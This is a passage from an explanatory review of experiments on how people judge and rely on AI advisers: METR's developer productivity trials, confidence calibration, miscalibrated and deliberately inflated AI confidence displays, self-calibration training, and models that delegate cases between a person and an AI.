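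The trial randomized when developers could use AI, so it is good evidence that access to AI slowed them down on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that their wrong beliefs slowed them down. Overoptimism plausibly contributed, because using the AI was optional, and a developer who cared only about speed and knew the AI would slow her down would not have used it. But developers may have had other reasons to use it, such as finding the work less tiring. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give accurate information to some developers and not others. The developers' wrong belief was also about time saved, not the AI's ability. A developer could know exactly how often an AI's code works and still misjudge how long the code takes to check.

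The slowdown finding itself is now out of date. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

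This is because developers' beliefs had affected the data. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. If developers were right about which tasks AI helped with most, the experiment left out many of the largest gains.

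Some evidence suggests that the developers were partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. If the difference is real, they could tell to some extent which tasks AI would speed up more, even though the first group had been badly wrong about the average.

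Newer estimates for people at AI companies are much higher. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output there. His calculation assumes that each line of code was as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The estimate also doesn't show whether developers now judge the benefit correctly. Some participants in METR's second experiment reported very large speed-ups, but METR treats such reports with caution because developers in the first experiment were so wrong about their own speed.

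## What helps people judge an AI teammate's ability?

Like the developers in METR's first trial, people often lack the evidence they need to judge an AI. Researchers have tried to help by reporting the AI's accuracy, showing its confidence in each answer, or correcting people's views of their own ability. Others have built models that choose between the person and the AI. These remedies often improve people's beliefs, their reliance on the AI, or the team's accuracy without improving the other two.

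### Telling people how accurate the AI is

If people misjudge an AI's average accuracy, the simplest remedy is to tell them the figure. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (*Beyond Predictions*, 2025) tested this with 272 people who guessed whether individuals in a US survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups received advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. Everyone practised on ten cases and then judged 40 more for a bonus. After each case, they learned whether their decision was right.

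| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer, and a statement that it was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answer, and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy, and its accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

The statement about overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed the AI by about 31%, compared with showing only the answers, but it hardly helped the team. The estimated increase was about as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Because the accuracy figure is the same for every case, it can correct bias in people's overall estimate of the AI's ability but can't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

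Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. To find the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted individuals into categories, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about each category. They followed the AI's wrong answers less often when this figure was low, but more often when it was high. The researchers had chosen cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a misleadingly high figure.

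Both groups averaged more than the 80% they would have scored by always copying the AI. The evidence is modest, because a joint test of all five groups narrowly misses significance (F = 2.26, when about 2.4 is needed) and the researchers collected data from the group without AI separately. Case-by-case information improved reliance, but the groups with an AI reported understanding it about equally well, whatever information they had seen.

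Another approach is to describe an AI's weaknesses in words. Cabrera and colleagues, cited in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), showed users descriptions of how an AI behaved on particular kinds of cases. This helped users recognise the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate.

People can also learn from feedback alone, but this takes time. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, even 16 rounds did not bring estimates fully into line with the true scores. Chance makes short records unreliable. Suppose an AI displays 80% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. A user would need to see about 84 answers before the usual margin of error shrank to that ten-point difference:

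2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 84) = 0.10

### When is a confidence score calibrated?

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) chose 20 cases on which their AI was calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten cases, and it got six right. On the other ten, its confidence averaged 80%, and it got eight right.

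Researchers usually measure departures from this standard by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number. The same 20 answers could come with different scores:

| Score on the ten cases with eight right | Score on the ten cases with six right | Calibration error | Discrimination index |
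|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0 points | 0.62 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| 90% | 70% | 10 points | 0.62 |

An AI that always displays 70% is perfectly calibrated here, but users can't tell from its score which answers to doubt. The scores of 90% and 70% are both too high, yet they separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the accurate scores do. A user who knew they were ten points too high could subtract the difference.

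Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, generalise this by asking which groups of cases a score is calibrated for. A score can be right on average for a large group but wrong for smaller groups within it. Suppose an AI displays 80% confidence for a set of patients. Its answers are right 95% of the time when the doctor's own observations support them and 65% of the time when they don't, and the two situations are equally common. The score is calibrated for the whole set, but it is too low when the doctor's observations support the answer and too high when they don't. Nalisnick and colleagues describe theoretical work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, who use this kind of information, which the AI's score doesn't reflect, to explain why calibrated scores often fail to improve decisions. They propose calibrating the AI's scores separately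 for different levels of the person's own confidence.

### What if the displayed confidence is wrong?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when an AI's confidence scores are miscalibrated. The 126 participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working without AI got 65.1% of the photographs right.

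Participants completed ten tasks without feedback, answered questions about the AI, and then completed 30 more tasks. Only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised that it was overconfident or underconfident, and most thought its confidence was appropriate. Participants adopted more advice from the overconfident AI and less from the underconfident one, and in both cases their accuracy improved less than that of people with the calibrated AI.

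In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave participants feedback after each of the first ten tasks and, after the tenth, showed them their own and the AI's overall accuracy. Participants again received no feedback on the 30 later tasks.

| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration: without and with help | Adopted the AI's advice: without and with help | Gain in accuracy: without and with help |
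|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29%, 76% | 40%, 45% | 6.5, 7.0 points |
| 70% | Not applicable | 57%, 59% | 11.9, 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26%, 74% | 70%, 46% | 7.2, 8.0 points |

Many more people now recognised the miscalibration, although this partly measured their memory of what the researchers had told them. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. None of the changes in accuracy gain was significant. With only 42 people in each group, an improvement of up to about four points could have gone undetected.

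People who learned that their AI was miscalibrated also trusted its predictions less. This could have been a sensible correction for the overconfident AI, because its scores suggested it was right 80% of the time. But average trust in the underconfident AI's predictions also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, although participants had learned that it was more accurate than its scores suggested. Participants who learned that their AI was well calibrated trusted its predictions significantly more than either of the other groups that received help, even though all three AIs were equally accurate.

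Participants seem to have assumed that because the AI's confidence scores were faulty, its answers were too. Li and colleagues suggest that they were applying social rules, under which an overconfident colleague seems arrogant and an underconfident one seems unskilled. This would fit CASA, but the experiment had no human adviser for comparison. Participants also weren't told the exact gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy. The statement about the overconfident AI gave an example with a 20-point gap, but the actual gap was ten points, which participants had to work out from ten tasks.

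People continued to accept less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice during the 30 tasks without feedback. But those tasks used more photographs of the same cities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would carry over to another kind of task. Behzad and colleagues also used the same kind of case for practice and testing. Feedback on one task could even mislead people about another, since Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their opinions of an AI between tasks.

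### Can overstated confidence improve decisions?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people sometimes decide better when the confidence shown with AI advice is too high. Their participants identified art periods, cities, sarcasm and income levels. They marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was presented as coming from an AI but was the average answer of earlier participants. The researchers told participants in the first round of data collection that the advice was about 80% accurate.

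In that round, people changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one model to predict whether someone would respond to the advice and another to predict how far they would move. They used both models to find the display that should produce the best final answers:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

A is the original confidence expressed as log odds. With α = 1, setting β to 0 leaves the displayed confidence unchanged, while setting β to 1 raises a score of 60% to 80% and a score of 80% to 92%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends.

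Vodrahalli and colleagues then tried the modified advice on new participants. In a British sample, with 50 people for each of two tasks, those who saw the modified advice ended up 5.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the original. The improvement was 8.5 points for art and 1.7 points for cities. When the researchers combined the British and American results, the overall improvement was significant (p = 0.009).

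This seems to conflict with the city photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, where people gained less accuracy from an overconfident AI. The difference in ability between people and the AI may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues' AI was only about five points more accurate than people working alone. In the art task, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. The American results fit this explanation, because accuracy rose more on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate.

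The original scores were also only roughly calibrated, with an average error of 7.4 points. Scores are often too low when researchers average many people's answers. If these scores were too low, part of the change may have corrected them rather than overstated them.

This method improves decisions by giving people a less accurate picture of the AI's certainty. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover this. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that if users found out, they might start to reject good advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use.

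### Estimating the person's chance of being right

Whether a person should follow an AI also depends on the person's own chance of being right, so Ma and colleagues (2023) estimated that chance for both the person and the AI on each case.

Participants first judged 20 people's incomes on their own. A program inferred the rules behind each participant's answers, such as a link between long education and high income, and the participant could edit them. For a new case, the program found the ten most similar past cases with known answers and checked how often the participant's rules would have been right. It gave closer cases more weight:

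chance of being right = (1/10) × Σ [wᵢ × cᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × 0.5], where wᵢ = 2 / (2 + dᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the rules give the right answer to past case i and 0 if they don't, and dᵢ measures how different that case is from the new one. If the rules get eight of ten past cases right and all ten are identical to the new one, the estimate is 80%. If dᵢ is 2 for all ten cases instead, each weight is one half and the estimate falls to 65%. The less similar the past cases are to the new one, the closer the estimate gets to 50%.

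In a preliminary study with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Their method picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups and an AI that was right 70% of the time. It compared three ways of using the estimated chances that the participant and the AI were right. The first displayed both chances. The second showed the AI's advice immediately unless the participant's chance was higher, in which case she was asked to answer before seeing it. The third hid the AI's answer when the participant's chance was higher and showed only an explanation of the factors behind it.

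| Condition | Final accuracy | Compared with AI confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 72.1% | |
| AI answer and its confidence | 72.0% | |
| Both chances displayed | 75.8% | p = 0.078 |
| Order of answers adapted | 76.7% | p = 0.027 |
| AI answer sometimes hidden | 75.4% | p = 0.078 |

Displaying the AI's confidence did not help here, unlike in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues. People accepted more of the AI's correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice. Adapting the order of answers gave about one more correct answer in 20 and was the only design with a clearly significant benefit over AI confidence alone.

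The three designs helped mainly by making people less likely to accept wrong advice. Participants' reported trust in the AI did not differ significantly between conditions, so the designs changed reliance more than attitudes. Two of them didn't require people to have an accurate belief about the AI's ability, because they changed when or whether people saw its answer. Hiding the answer also kept people from benefiting when it was right.

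When participants saw estimates of how likely they and the AI were to be right, about a third said they followed whichever of the two had the higher chance. A quarter said they ignored the estimates, and nearly as many doubted that a system could estimate their ability. People who overrate themselves may be especially unwilling to accept a low estimate.

### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

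The alternative is to help people judge their own chances of being right, which Caplin and colleagues had not tried. Ma and colleagues tried this in 2024, in three studies that also used income prediction.

The first study measured the confidence of 94 people without trying to change it. People whose self-confidence was less well calibrated more often ended up wrong, both when the AI was right (ρ = 0.40) and when it was wrong (ρ = 0.34). These are correlations, so skill or care could have affected both people's calibration and their final answers.

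The second study compared three remedies with a control group. Its 241 participants worked without AI:

- Some had to name features that favoured the opposite answer and give the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- Others could bet up to ten coins on each answer, with every 200 coins worth $1.
- A third group made 20 extra predictions with feedback. After each, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. At the end, a chart compared their confidence with their accuracy.

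Considering the opposite answer and receiving feedback both reduced calibration error, but betting did not. People found considering the opposite more complex and mentally demanding. All three groups answered more accurately than the control group. The control group was less well calibrated than the feedback and consider-the-opposite groups but rated its own confidence as more appropriate than they rated theirs, so people who need such help may not realise it.

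In the third study, 57 people received the feedback training and 60 did not. Everyone then worked with an AI that showed its confidence. The trained group had a smaller calibration error in their first answers, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected less of the AI's correct advice and made more accurate final decisions, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong advice.

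Better self-judgment may not be the only cause of this improvement. The training also let people practice predicting incomes and showed them the correct answers, while the comparison group went straight from demonstration tasks to the main task. The measure of missed advice counts every wrong final answer when the AI was right, so it would also improve if people became better at the task. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give both groups the same practice and answers, but show only one group how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

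### Letting another model choose

A separate model can also decide whether the person or the AI handles each case, so the system doesn't rely on the person's judgment of the AI. Content moderation often works this way. A model removes obviously prohibited posts and sends ambiguous ones to a human moderator.

Nalisnick and colleagues analyse what such a delegation model must know. It should send a case to the person whenever

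chance that the person is right, given what the delegation model can see > the AI's confidence in its answer

The model's estimate of the person's chance doesn't need to be exact, as long as it falls on the correct side of this threshold. But the model must distinguish cases where the person is better from cases where the AI is better, which people often can't do. In the earlier example of a team that could reach 80%, a delegation model that used only each member's average score would give every task to the person, and the team would score 70%.

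Delegation becomes harder when the person's strengths vary subtly from case to case. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a delegation model might then have to capture so much of an expert's knowledge that the team no longer needs her.

Even a perfect delegation model, which assigns each case to a person or an AI, may fall short if the person uses information the model doesn't have. Suppose an AI reads a certain kind of scan correctly 75% of the time. A doctor reads it correctly 95% of the time when she knows something relevant about the patient's history and 45% when she doesn't. The two situations are equally common, so her average is 70%. The delegation model has only the scan, so it always chooses the AI and the team scores 75%. If its input also showed whether she knew something relevant, it would choose her when she did and the team would score 85%. More scans wouldn't help, because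 they don't contain the missing information. The loss disappears only if her extra information never changes which of them is more likely to be right.

One way to use her information is to collect her answer on every case and combine it with the AI's, since her answer reflects what she knows. A common formula multiplies the AI's probability for each possible answer by the chance that the person would have given her answer if it were true. If the AI puts the chance of "yes" at 80%, and a person who is right 70% of the time in either case also answers "yes", the combined chance is

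(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%

But this treats the two answers as independent evidence. If she only looked at the same scan as the AI, that is a mistake called correlation neglect. If the AI had already used all the information in the scan, the right figure would still be 80%.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the best-calibrated version of an AI produces the best predictions when combined with human judgments. It never did in a test using 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people. It did in a second test on skin lesions, in which the AI saw only the image and a simulated human saw only details such as the patient's age and sex.
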